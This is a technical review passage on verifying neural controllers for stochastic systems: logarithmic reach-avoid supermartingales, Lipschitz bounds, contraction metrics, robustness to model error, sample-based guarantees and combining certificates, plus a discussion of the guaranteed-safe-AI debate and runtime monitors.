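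The verifier has to compute this sum for every cell of the state space, so the number of terms is the number of state cells times the number of noise cells. The number of noise cells also grows exponentially with the number of noise components.

### Why a high probability is hard to check

For p = 0.999999, a RASM must rise from at most 1 on the initial set to at least a million on the unsafe set. In the running example, the two sets are 0.5 apart, so V must have a slope of about two million somewhere between them. A check with a single Lipschitz constant then needs an extremely fine grid everywhere, including where V is nearly flat.

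Badings and colleagues avoid this by training a function U that stands for the logarithm of V. It is a logarithmic RASM if

- U(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state,
- U(x) ≥ log(1/(1−p)) for every unsafe state,
- for some ε > 0, log E[exp U(x(t+1)) | x(t) = x] ≤ U(x) − ε for every state x outside the target with U(x) < log(1/(1−p)).

For p = 0.999999, the required rise is log(10⁶) ≈ 13.8, and a slope of 28 is enough in the running example.

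The exponential of U is an ordinary RASM, so it gives the same guarantee. By the third condition, the average of exp U falls by at least the fixed fraction 1 − e^(−ε) at each step. This condition is somewhat harder to satisfy than one requiring the average of U itself to fall, because the average of an exponential gives extra weight to high values. (The paper prints "easier" here, but its argument requires "harder".) The fixed fraction also bounds the chance that a run is still under way after a given number of steps. For V = cosh(10x)/cosh(5), ε is 0.094, and this chance drops below 1% after 71 steps.

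The gain comes from how errors enter the check. Suppose that every state in a cell is within r of the midpoint, and that the value of U at the next state changes by at most K times the distance between two starting states. Moving from the midpoint to another state in the cell then changes U at the next state by at most Kr, whatever the disturbance is. It changes exp U by at most the factor e^(Kr), and the average changes by at most the same factor. After taking logarithms, the verifier therefore only has to show at each midpoint that

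log E[exp U(next state)] < (lowest value of U in the cell) − Kr.

For an ordinary RASM, the corresponding test compares E[V(next state)] with the lowest V in the cell, and K depends on the steepest slope of V. For cosh(10x)/cosh(5), that slope is 1,484, and a uniform grid between 0.3 and 1 needs about 34,000 cells. The logarithm of the same function has a slope of at most 10 and needs only about 60 cells. Both checks prove the same probability, 0.9933.

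### Tighter Lipschitz constants for networks

Computing the smallest Lipschitz constant of a neural network exactly is intractable, so verifiers use an upper bound. The simplest bound multiplies one number per layer, which can be wasteful. Badings and colleagues illustrate this with the network

max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) + 2 max(0, −x₁ + x₂).

If x₁ changes by 1, the expressions inside the brackets change by 4 and by 1, a total of 5. The largest weight in the second layer is 2, so the simple bound is 5 × 2 = 10. But the unit that changes by 4 has weight 1, and the unit that changes by 1 has weight 2. Multiplying each change by its own weight gives a smaller bound of 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6.

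The second improvement writes max(0, z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The first term is linear, so changes of opposite sign can cancel across layers. This lowers the bound to 4, which is the true value. On the networks in the experiments, computing such a bound took 0.2 seconds. An existing specialised program took 0.5 seconds to produce its first bound, which was 40% larger on average, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a better bound than the new method's.

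### Results for reach-avoid supermartingales

Badings and colleagues built both improvements into a learner-verifier loop and ran each task ten times with a limit of 30 minutes. They counted a task as solved if at least eight runs finished. For comparison, they wrote their own version of the method of Žikelić and colleagues, which uses ordinary RASMs and the simple Lipschitz bound.

| Task, two state variables | Average time for p = 0.999999 | Highest p with the earlier method |
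|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 42 seconds | 0.999, in 699 seconds |
| Linear system, harder layout | 175 seconds | None, even at 0.8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 137 seconds | 0.8, in 721 seconds |
| Collision avoidance | 137 seconds | 0.8, in 252 seconds |

The logarithm contributed more than the Lipschitz bounds. With the logarithm alone, the method reached p = 0.999999 on every task except the harder layout, compared with none for the better Lipschitz bounds alone. With both, raising p from 0.8 to 0.999999 left the average time for the linear system about the same (47 and 42 seconds). On the other three tasks, the time rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2, for example from 69 to 137 seconds for collision avoidance.

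Of the two tasks with three variables, a larger version of the linear system reached 0.999999 in about 7.5 minutes on average, and a robot moving in a plane reached 0.9999 but not 0.999999. With four variables, the loop certified 0.9999 within 90 minutes in five of ten runs. The logarithm removes most of the extra computation needed to certify a high probability, but a grid still has to cover the state space, so the computation grows with the dimension as before.

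### Matrix inequalities for contraction metrics

For a contraction metric, the verifier has to show that the matrix Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM + 2λM has no positive eigenvalue at any state in the region. A single state with a positive eigenvalue breaks the proof, because neighbouring trajectories passing through it might not approach each other at the claimed rate. Interval arithmetic gives limits on each entry of the matrix over a cell. The verifier then has to bound the largest eigenvalue of any matrix whose entries lie within these limits.

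*Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (Davydov, 2025) builds a single matrix G for each cell. The diagonal entries of G are the upper limits, and the other entries are the largest absolute values that the limits allow. If G has no positive eigenvalue, neither does any matrix in the cell. However, using absolute values can make this test very conservative. The 3 × 3 matrix with −1 in every position has no positive eigenvalue, but its G has the eigenvalue 1. Dividing the cell further doesn't help in this case, because the problem occurs even at a single state.

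*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) removes this loss with a theorem by Jiří Rohn. Let cᵢⱼ be the midpoint of the limits for an entry and rᵢⱼ half the distance between them. For every choice of signs sᵢ = ±1, the method forms the matrix with entries cᵢⱼ + sᵢsⱼrᵢⱼ and computes the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part. The largest value found is exactly the maximum of this eigenvalue over all matrices within the limits. For ten state variables this takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 eigenvalue computations, whereas trying every combination of limits would take 2¹⁰⁰.

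They also rearrange the contraction condition before applying the interval bounds, so that fewer variables are repeated. With one state variable, M = Θ² and rate 0.5, the usual form is 2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ̇ + Θ², which they would rearrange as 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + 0.5)). Suppose Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, its rate of change Θ̇ between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper limit of 1.5 for the usual form, which is too high to prove contraction, and 0 for the rearranged form, which is low enough.

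Controllers with sharp corners, such as networks built from max(0, z), need a different method because the Jacobian J does not exist everywhere. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares nearby states directly. For every state x in the region and every small displacement δ, the length of f(x+δ) − f(x) in the metric M(f(x)) must be at most ρ < 1 times the length of δ in the metric M(x). α,β-CROWN can handle this single inequality between numbers, but it has to search over x and δ together, which doubles the number of variables.

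Both sides of the inequality are zero at δ = 0, so a verifier that requires a strictly positive lower bound on the margin fails on any cell that contains δ = 0, however small. Li and colleagues do not explain how their check treats these cells, and a reviewer should ask them to.

| Method | System | Verified region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Van der Pol oscillator, 2 variables | 100% | 109 seconds |
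| Li and colleagues | Polynomial system, 2 variables | 92.8% | 290 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Two connected generators, 2 variables | 100% | 62 seconds |
| Li and colleagues | Pendulum with a neural controller, 2 variables | 88.6% | 5.8 hours |
| Davydov | Pendulum with a neural controller, 2 variables | Angle ±160°, angular velocity ±5.33 | 20,000 rounds of training |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | Quadrotor with a neural controller, 10 variables | Position ±10, velocity ±5, roll and pitch ±22.5°, yaw ±90°, thrust within a third of hovering thrust | 644 seconds |

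The percentages are shares of the region in which a Lyapunov function already proved that the system converges to its resting point. The times are not directly comparable, because those of Li and colleagues cover only verification, while the 644 seconds also include training the controller and the metric. That training used the interval bounds as its loss, so it favoured metrics that are easy to check.

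The quadrotor result is the most impressive in the table, but it does not yet give a useful tube. Training required a rate of 0.1 and eigenvalues of M between 1 and 50, so the general formula gives a radius of (D/0.1)√50 ≈ 71D for a disturbance of size D. The tube must fit inside the verified region, where roll and pitch may vary by only 0.39 radians, so by this bound D can be at most 0.0055. Harapanahalli and colleagues also leave for future work the conditions that trajectories stay in the region and that the control inputs respect their limits. Some simulated trajectories left the region, though the controller brought them back.

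Davydov derives the test for a rate of zero and gives no positive rate for the pendulum. A rate of zero shows only that distances between trajectories do not grow, so the deviation under a constant disturbance could increase without limit.

A positive rate throughout the verified region does not guarantee convergence from every point in it, because trajectories may leave the region. Preciado certified the generator model on a square with both variables within ±0.25, then used the system's energy to find a smaller region that trajectories cannot leave. This smaller region covers about 43% of the square, and the convergence guarantee applies to trajectories that start there.

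### What a positive answer relies on

Computers round after almost every operation, which can invalidate a certificate that has no margin. For the barrier certificate x⁴ in the running example, the smallest valid growth allowance is β = 0.00092439. If a program rounds this down to 0.000924, the polynomial that must be nonnegative is negative near |x| = 0.18, so the certificate is invalid. Rounding up to 0.000925 makes the certificate valid and barely loosens the safety bound.

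A verifier can guard against this by outward rounding, rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Preciado's verifier treats the stored parameters as exact numbers, computes polynomial coefficients in exact fractions and rounds outward from then on. Only a positive answer needs this care. A verifier can use ordinary arithmetic to reject candidates, because a wrong rejection wastes time but does not produce a false guarantee. A positive answer still depends on the processor and the arithmetic library behaving as specified.

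A proof requires a guaranteed upper bound on the expected value. During training, programs estimate the expected value by averaging over simulated disturbances, and this estimate can be too low. The problem is worse for steep functions, because rare disturbances contribute much of their expected value. The disturbances that contribute most are about two standard deviations from the mean for cosh(20x) and about five for cosh(50x).

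Similarly, the largest slope found at sampled states is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but the check needs an upper bound. A contraction rate estimated by sampling, as for the simulated aircraft, has the same weakness.

The verified controller must be the one that runs on the machine. Software that stores the network's weights with less precision, clips its output or runs it at a different frequency changes the closed loop. Suppose the vehicle in the running example applies u = −0.15x instead of u = −0.2x. The function 4x² is still a valid RASM, since it falls by 0.06 at the edge of the target. But cosh(10x)/cosh(5) now rises there, so its guarantee of 0.9933 no longer follows. Similarly, Li and colleagues verified equations in steps of 0.05 time units, so their results apply to those equations and not to the continuous systems they approximate.

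### Machine-checked proofs

A valid certificate gives a guarantee only if the theorem connecting the two is correct, and several published theorems about these certificates are wrong. Examples are the first theorem of Prajna and Jadbabaie, the time-independent corollary of Mazouz and colleagues, and the bound of Neustroev and colleagues on staying in the target. A proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle would not have accepted a proof of any of them.

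Machine-checked theorems exist for systems without noise. Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that their Lyapunov and barrier conditions imply stability and safety. Lean also checks the inequalities that their method sends to it. The method fixes each statement in advance, lets the language model write only the proof, and rejects any proof that has gaps or adds axioms. If a solver settles an inequality instead, the result depends on the solver being correct. If the solver records its reasoning in a format such as Alethe, a smaller program can check that reasoning. In 2017, Brandon Bohrer and colleagues used both Isabelle and Coq to verify the logic underlying KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix differential equations with discrete steps.

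For random disturbances, Žikelić and colleagues and Badings and colleagues prove their theorems on paper. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) identifies supermartingale convergence and the maximal inequality as the two results from probability theory that the reach-avoid rule relies on. Lean's mathematical library already contains Doob's convergence theorem and the theorem about stopped processes that implies the maximal inequality. Isabelle's archive also contains the convergence theorem.

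The bound α + βH for barrier certificates would be the easiest to formalise. Its proof, by induction on the number of remaining steps, requires only that a larger function has a larger average, so it needs neither the convergence theorem nor the maximal inequality. For RASMs, the bound on the expected arrival time shows that almost every run ends, so a formal proof could omit the convergence theorem and use only the maximal inequality.

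### Checks for a reviewer

1. Write down the claim with its initial, unsafe and target sets, its horizon and its probability. Compare it with the conclusion of the theorem, and compare the theorem's conditions with those that the program checked.
2. Find the region on which the verifier proved the conditions. Check how the proof accounts for runs that leave it. For a contraction metric, check that the tube and the shortest curves inside it stay in the region.
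3. Make sure that the cells cover the whole region. A cell that straddles the edge of the target must still satisfy the decrease condition, and a cell that touches the unsafe set must satisfy the condition for unsafe states.
4. Ask whether the verifier left out any states, such as a small neighbourhood of the origin, or replaced a function by an approximation.
5. Count a timeout, a δ-sat answer or a test on samples as unproved.
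6. Check that the expected value is an upper bound, that it includes the tails of the noise, and that it uses the distribution named in the claim.
7. Find out how the program obtained each Lipschitz constant, and check that the constant and the grid measure distance in the same way. Badings and colleagues, for example, add up the differences over all variables, so their cells have to become narrower as the number of variables grows.
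8. Check that the program rounds outward, or that the smallest margin is far larger than any possible rounding error.
9. For a contraction metric, ask for the proven rate and the limits on the eigenvalues of M, and calculate the radius of the tube from them.
10. Compare the verified network file with the deployed one, including the scaling of inputs, the clipping of outputs and the length of the time step.
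11. Run the check again with a program that shares no code with the search, using the saved list of cells if there is one.
12. Try to refute the result. Calculate one step by hand from the corners of the initial set, evaluate the conditions at random states in high precision, and simulate from the worst starting points.

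## Judging a bound when the model or the noise is uncertain

A certificate is a proof about a model, so if the real noise is stronger than the modelled noise, the bound can be wrong even when every inequality in the proof is correct. Certificates vary widely in how much extra noise they can tolerate, even when they are for the same system.

### How much extra noise a certificate tolerates

In the running example, x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t), the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) V = cosh(10x)/cosh(5) proves a success probability of 0.9933 for noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1. The expected next value of V is e^(50σ²) cosh(8x)/cosh(5). If σ is actually 0.15, the factor e^(50σ²) rises from 1.65 to 3.08, and V falls on average only where cosh(10x) > 3.08 cosh(8x), that is, where |x| > 0.563. Between the edge of the target and |x| = 0.563, V rises on average, by up to 0.154 per step. Every initial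 state outside the target lies in this band, so the theorem no longer gives a lower bound on the probability of success.

The same function V still works as a barrier certificate, because the expected value of a barrier certificate may increase slightly at each step. Dividing V by its value at |x| = 1 gives α = 0.0067 and β = 0.00103, so the probability of entering the unsafe set within 20 steps is at most 0.027. The same calculation gives 0.0079 for σ = 0.1. The true probability of failure has grown far more than this bound, from at most 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ to at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁴.

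The RASMs from earlier sections differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate:

| V(x) | p | Valid for σ below |
|---|---|---|
| 4x² | 0.75 | 0.180 |
| 16x⁴ | 0.9375 | 0.112 |
| cosh(10x)/cosh(5) | 0.9933 | 0.109 |
| cosh(20x) with a step inside the target | 0.99994 | 0.1002 |

The last certificate has the best bound, but it fails if the noise is 0.25% stronger than assumed. A reviewer should therefore ask how much stronger the noise can get before a certificate fails, as well as asking for the probability.

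### Certifying a whole set of models

A designer who knows only that σ is at most 0.15 can look for a certificate that is valid for every such σ. V = cosh(4x)/cosh(2) is one. Stronger noise always raises the expected next value of V, so checking σ = 0.15 is enough. This certificate proves p = 0.86, so the bound on the failure probability is 0.14, about 20 times the original 0.0067.

The function 4x² proves p = 0.75 for a larger set of models, with any coefficient between −0.85 and 0.85 in place of 0.8 and any noise with mean zero and standard deviation up to 0.15, Gaussian or not. The condition holds for each of these models at each state, so the model may change from one step to the next. The set does not include models with a constant push. With the original coefficient and σ = 0.1, a constant push of 0.043 is enough to stop 4x² from falling at the edge of the target.

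The most cautious choice is to require safety under every disturbance within known limits, whatever its probability. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, tried this on ten test systems with two to six state variables. For each system, they looked for a region that no disturbance within those limits could push it out of, and they found one for only three.

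### Widening the tube to cover model error

Contraction metrics offer a simple way to include model error. If the model's prediction of the next state is wrong by at most E, the designer adds E to the limit on the disturbance. In the running example with |w| ≤ 0.1 and the plan x* = 0, the radius of the tube becomes

(0.1 + E)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 + 5E,

so the safety proof holds for any E below 0.1.

If the true coefficient is 0.85, the error is 0.05|x|, which is at most 0.05 inside the safe set, and the radius is 0.75. But a state that never leaves |x| ≤ 0.75 has an error of at most 0.0375, which reduces the radius to 0.69. Repeating the argument brings the radius down to 0.667. A constant disturbance of 0.1 can push the true system exactly that far, so the bound is tight in this case.

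With Gaussian noise, the designer has to add the error to the radius of the tube rather than to the variance, because a systematic error can push in the same direction at every step instead of averaging out. An error of at most E increases the radius of the 20-step tube with a 1% failure probability from 0.68 to 0.68 + 5E, so the plan x* = 0 stays safe for E up to 0.064. E must bound the error throughout the region that contains the tube, and the largest error seen in tests is only a lower bound on E.

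### Learning the noise from samples

Wu and colleagues treat the case where the designer knows the equation f but not the distribution of the disturbance. They assume that the disturbances are bounded and that each is an independent draw from the same distribution. The designer records M of them and searches for a function h that is at most zero outside the safe set and satisfies

h(f(x, w)) ≥ 0.99 h(x)

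for every safe state x and every recorded disturbance w. Let S be the set of safe states where h > 0. None of the recorded disturbances can push the system out of S.

A new disturbance might. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi published in 2006, limits the probability of this. If h is linear in its m coefficients and

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

then with confidence at least 1 − δ, a new disturbance breaks the condition with probability at most ε. A system that starts in S then stays there for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k. The number m appears because a function with more coefficients can fit the accidents of a particular sample more closely.

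In the first test, the safe set is a disc and h is a degree-four polynomial in two variables, with 15 coefficients. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires 4,382 samples, and the five-step guarantee is 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. S covers 65% of the disc, compared with 45% for the region that is safe under every disturbance, but the search took 463 seconds instead of four. With ε = 0.5, S covers 86% of the disc and the search took under four seconds, but the five-step guarantee drops to 0.03. The method found a nonempty S for seven of the ten systems.

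Wu and colleagues also give a formula for functions that are not linear in their coefficients:

M ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + N ln(40/ε)).

Here N is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of functions can fit. With N = 15 and the same ε and δ, this requires about 66,000 samples. The guarantee also covers only one step, from a state that the user fixes in advance. After that step the system is in a random state, and the stated confidence does not carry over to it.

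Their third method replaces the expected value in an ordinary stochastic barrier certificate with the average over the samples plus a margin τ. It produced a bound for a jet-engine model on which the scenario method failed. The allowance for growth was 0.0479, against 0.0379 with the distribution known, and the difference is the margin of 0.01. The guarantee again covers one step from one state. The method also needs far more data. With the settings of the first test, their formula requires at least 20 million samples. A simulator can supply that many, but a vehicle on a test track probably can't.

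Knowing the form of the distribution saves most of this effort. Suppose the noise in the running example is known to be Gaussian with mean zero, and the measured disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1. The certificate 4x² requires only that σ be below 0.18, which thirteen measurements establish with 99% confidence. The certificate 16x⁴ needs about 240 measurements, cosh(10x)/cosh(5) about 390, and the certificate with the step about 450,000.

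A designer should not test a certificate on the samples used to choose it, as if it had been fixed beforehand. Wu and colleagues suspect this error in several earlier papers, which apply a bound for one fixed function to a function chosen using the data. Testing on fresh samples avoids the problem. If a finished h satisfies its condition for all of 688 new disturbances, then ε = 0.01 holds with 99.9% confidence, however the designer found h.

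### Reading "95% safe with 99% confidence"

The two percentages in such a statement refer to different random events. The 95% means that, if the certificate is valid, at most 5% of future runs fail on average. The 99% refers to the data, so if many teams each collected their own samples and followed the same procedure, at most 1% of them would get a certificate whose 95% claim is false.

Multiplying the two numbers hides the fact that misleading data can affect every vehicle that relies on the same certificate. For a single vehicle, the chance that the procedure accepts a certificate and the vehicle then fails is at most 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. If 1,000 vehicles rely on the same certificate and it is valid, at most 50 of them fail on average. If the data were misleading, all 1,000 could fail, and a backup vehicle would probably fail too.

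The confidence level also does not give the probability that an accepted certificate is valid. Suppose the noise is so strong that the claim is false for every certificate the search could return. At 99% confidence, the procedure may still accept a certificate in up to 1% of attempts, and every certificate it accepts is wrong. A team that collects 100 data sets and reports only the one that passed cannot claim 99% confidence in the result. A reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts came before the reported one.

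High confidence takes far fewer samples to achieve than a high probability of safety. With 15 coefficients, a claim of 95% safety over five steps at 99% confidence needs 3,842 samples. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% increases this to 5,647, while extending the claim to 100 steps increases it to about 76,000. No number of samples helps if the conditions change, so wind measured in summer gives no confidence about winter.

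### Recovering a guarantee after a local change

Sometimes the designer knows where the model has become wrong but not how, for instance when water has spilled in one room of a warehouse. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how much of a RASM's guarantee survives. Let v be the smallest value of V in the changed region. If v is at least 1, the new guarantee is

p′ = min(p, 1 − 1/v),

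whatever the new dynamics are. The RASM proof counts a run as failed as soon as V reaches 1/(1−p), so it never uses the dynamics above that level. Lowering the level to v puts the whole changed region on the failed side, and the old proof applies everywhere else.

In the running example with V = cosh(10x)/cosh(5), if ice makes the dynamics unknown for |x| ≥ 0.8, then v = 20.1 and the guarantee drops from 0.9933 to 0.950. It drops to 0.865 if the ice begins at |x| = 0.7, and to 0 if it begins at |x| = 0.5. The method also gives no guarantee with this V when σ rises to 0.15 everywhere, because the fourth condition then fails from the edge of the target outwards, and V is only 0.14 at that edge.

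Lutz and colleagues take the minimum over all changed states, including any in the target. The target states can be left out, because V need not decrease there. If they are included, a change confined to the target would appear to invalidate a guarantee that still holds.

The VeRecycle experiments use a simulated robot in a warehouse with nine rooms. One neural policy takes the robot from room 4 to room 5 with a certified probability of 0.88. When room 2 becomes unknown, the guarantee drops to 0.70, although the route does not pass through room 2. Over 63 combinations of task and changed room, training and verifying a new certificate took 919 seconds on average, and VeRecycle computed its guarantee in about a thousandth of that time. For the certificates that were already high in all rooms off the route, VeRecycle gave an average guarantee of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for new certificates.

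The second experiment covers the whole journey from room 0 to room 8. The program updates the guarantee for each policy and then picks the route with the highest product. The average guarantees were:

| Method | Changed room next to the final room | Other changed room | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Retraining from the old certificate | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| New certificate from scratch | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

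VeRecycle did worse next to the final room because the certificates for both policies leading into that room had needlessly low values elsewhere. Retraining raised those values. It therefore makes sense to run VeRecycle first and retrain only if the bound it gives is too low.

### The dispute over world models

All these remedies require some reliable knowledge, such as a limit on the error or where the model changed. In guaranteed safe AI, a verifier checks an AI system against a specification relative to a world model, and the main dispute about this scheme is whether such knowledge is available outside engineering.

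Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. The guarantee can also account for uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This calculation is correct, but ε must be obtained separately. With ε = 0.001, the probability that the model fails within 20 steps could be as high as 2%, more than 160 times the 0.00012 from the hyperbolic cosine barrier certificate, so improving that certificate would barely strengthen the overall guarantee.

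Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody will soon have models good enough for strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. Engineers proved that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions. Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life, whereas Dickson thinks predicting a new virus's effect would require simulating a human body for years.

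*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from a co-author of the position paper, argues that a guarantee does not require such precise predictions, and that a model covering every possible behaviour is enough, even if it also includes some impossible ones. To show that a virus cannot infect people, for example, one could check that none of its proteins can help it enter a human cell. The reply accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says even the biology behind such proposals is far beyond current science.

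In the running example, allowing for more possible models lowered p from 0.9933 to 0.86 and then to 0.75, and a large enough set of models leaves no useful bound. Each field therefore needs a set that is certain to contain reality but is still small enough to prove something. Nobody has yet produced such a set for a virus or a society.

Some of the disagreement is about how much the proposal's advocates promise. Dickson thinks they promise failure rates of zero, but Martinez Suñe points out that the specification may allow a small probability of harm. In a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro adds that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter replies that this helps to prove that a program does its job, but not that it harms nothing else on the internet, since that would require a model of everything the program might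 interact with.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that many of the most worrying scenarios of losing control over AI assume a system that can reliably carry out complicated plans. They think it reasonable to infer that if AI can become powerful enough to seriously endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This does not follow, because such a system could correct its plans as it goes, as people do, and whatever model it has might be impossible to audit.

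The two sides disagree less about where the method works. In the reply, the co-author recommends it for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and advises against using it for chatbots. Dickson expects formal verification to keep improving self-driving cars and critical software. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), from the British funder ARIA, reports that ARIA's programme has since widened from the control of physical systems to software and hardware verification. These problems are easier because a model can be much closer to exact. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it is not a concession to the critics. But as proving gets faster, more of the remaining difficulty lies in the model. Ammann writes that as verification grows, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people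 have to audit.

Dickson's last objection is that a user cannot tell whether the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. In reply, the co-author proposes cryptographic authentication and secure hardware. Ammann's programme still lists this problem as needing research.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend comparing observations with the model and switching to a backup controller if they don't match, as does a co-author's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A critic commenting on the reply calls such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This objection overlooks that the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, which the monitor can test and the proof cannot.

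In the running example, the monitor can compute each disturbance as w(t) = x(t+1) − 0.8 x(t). It starts with a score of 1 and at each step multiplies it by

(2/3) exp(27.8 w(t)²),

which is the likelihood of w(t) for σ = 0.15 divided by its likelihood for σ = 0.1. If the model is right, this factor averages 1, so the score is a nonnegative supermartingale. By the maximal inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.001. An alarm at that level therefore almost never sounds by mistake, however long the system runs. If σ is really 0.15, the alarm sounds after a little over 30 steps on average.

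That is useful for a plant that runs all year, but too slow for a vehicle that takes about three steps to reach its target. A fleet could pool its measurements and detect the change sooner. The monitor also gets data only from states the system visits, so it can't detect ice on a part of the road that no vehicle has reached.

The backup controller needs a guarantee that still holds under the error that triggered the alarm. Just switching off a car's controller would be dangerous. The black-box simplex architecture, one design in the co-author's reply, lets an advanced controller act only while the system remains in a region from which a simpler controller can bring it back to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a few steps ahead for the advanced controller. The long-term proof depends on the simpler controller, whose certificate should allow for a wider set of models.

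## Combining certificates into one safety argument

A delivery robot may have to reach a loading bay, avoid people on the way and then wait there safely. One certificate rarely guarantees all of this, so the safety argument for the whole job has to combine several bounds. The arithmetic is short, but each rule for combining bounds has a condition that is easy to overlook.

### Rules for adding and multiplying

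Suppose one certificate limits the chance that a closed loop enters a region U₁ to δ₁, and another limits the chance that the same closed loop enters U₂ to δ₂. The chance of entering either region is at most δ₁ + δ₂, whether or not the two failures are independent. Multiplying the success probabilities instead can overstate the probability of avoiding both regions. If two claims each hold with probability 0.9 and their failures never coincide, both hold with probability 0.8, but the product is 0.81. For barrier certificates, the sum B₁ + B₂ is a barrier certificate for the union of the two regions, with constants α₁ + α₂ and β₁ + β₂.

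Successive phases multiply. The reason is the strong Markov property, which concerns a random time T that an observer can recognise when it comes, such as the first arrival at the target. After T, the system behaves like one that starts afresh from x(T), whatever happened before. Suppose that phase 1 succeeds with probability at least p₁ and ends somewhere in a set S, and that phase 2 succeeds with probability at least p₂ from every state in S. Then

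P(both succeed) = E[1(phase 1 succeeds) · P(phase 2 succeeds from x(T))] ≥ p₁p₂,

where 1(…) is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The state must contain everything that affects the future. If gusts last for several steps, or the controller keeps a running average, the state needs entries for the wind and the average.

When two certificates bound the same probability, the designer can use the better bound but cannot multiply the two. For example, the gambler who starts with £20 reaches £100 with probability exactly 0.2, so two different proofs that this probability is at most 0.2 do not give a bound of 0.04. The designer can choose the better bound separately for each starting state.

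### The running example in two phases

Suppose the system x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t) must first reach |x| ≤ 0.3 without entering the unsafe set, and then stay safe for 20 more steps. The reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM) cosh(10x)/cosh(5) gives a lower bound of 0.9933 on the probability that the first phase succeeds.

The second phase can start anywhere in the target. For the barrier certificate cosh(20x)/cosh(20), this lowers α to cosh(6)/cosh(20) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, while β is still 3.72 × 10⁻⁶. The failure probability over 20 steps is at most α + 20β ≈ 0.000075. Both phases therefore succeed with probability at least

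0.9933 × 0.999925 ≈ 0.993.

Nearly all the remaining failure probability comes from the first phase, so a better barrier certificate would hardly help. The RASM with a step inside the target lowers the total failure bound from 0.0068 to 0.00014.

If the system must arrive within 20 steps and then stay safe for 20 more, the task ends within 40 steps. For starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, the barrier certificate bounds the probability of becoming unsafe in those 40 steps by 0.00019. The probability that the system is still under way after 20 steps is at most 0.0091. Both bounds apply to the same closed loop and the same starts, so the probability of failure is at most their sum, 0.0093, and the task succeeds with probability at least 0.99.

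All of this assumes the model is right. Suppose that reviewers judge this to be 99% likely, and count every run as a failure if the model is wrong. The two-phase task without the deadline then succeeds with probability at least

0.99 × 0.993 ≈ 0.983.

The factor 0.99 enters once because both phases use the same model. Better certificates can raise the result to 0.99 at most.

A certificate with weaker assumptions can recover some of the loss. Suppose the reviewers are 99.9% confident that the coefficient lies between −0.85 and 0.85 and that the noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.15. For all these models, 4x² gives a success probability of at least 0.75 in the first phase. In the second phase, x² rises by at most 0.0225 per step on average, so the failure bound is 0.09 + 20 × 0.0225 = 0.54. Both phases succeed with probability at least 0.75 × 0.46 = 0.345, and the total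 becomes

0.99 × 0.9932 + 0.009 × 0.345 ≈ 0.986.

### Eroding the safe set

Liu and colleagues' set erosion method uses a probabilistic tube to reduce checking the safety of a noisy system to checking a noise-free one. Let C be the safe set, and let r(t) be the radius at time t of a tube around the noise-free trajectory that contains the whole noisy trajectory up to time T with probability at least 1 − δ. The eroded set at time t consists of the states around which a ball of radius r(t) fits inside C. They prove that if the noise-free system, from every initial state, is in the eroded set at every time up to T, then the noisy system stays in C up to T with probability at least 1 − δ.

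As long as the run stays in the tube, the actual state lies in the ball around the noise-free state, which is contained in C. The noise-free half of the argument holds with certainty, so δ is the whole failure probability. If the system also has a bounded disturbance with unknown statistics, the noise-free half must hold for every such disturbance.

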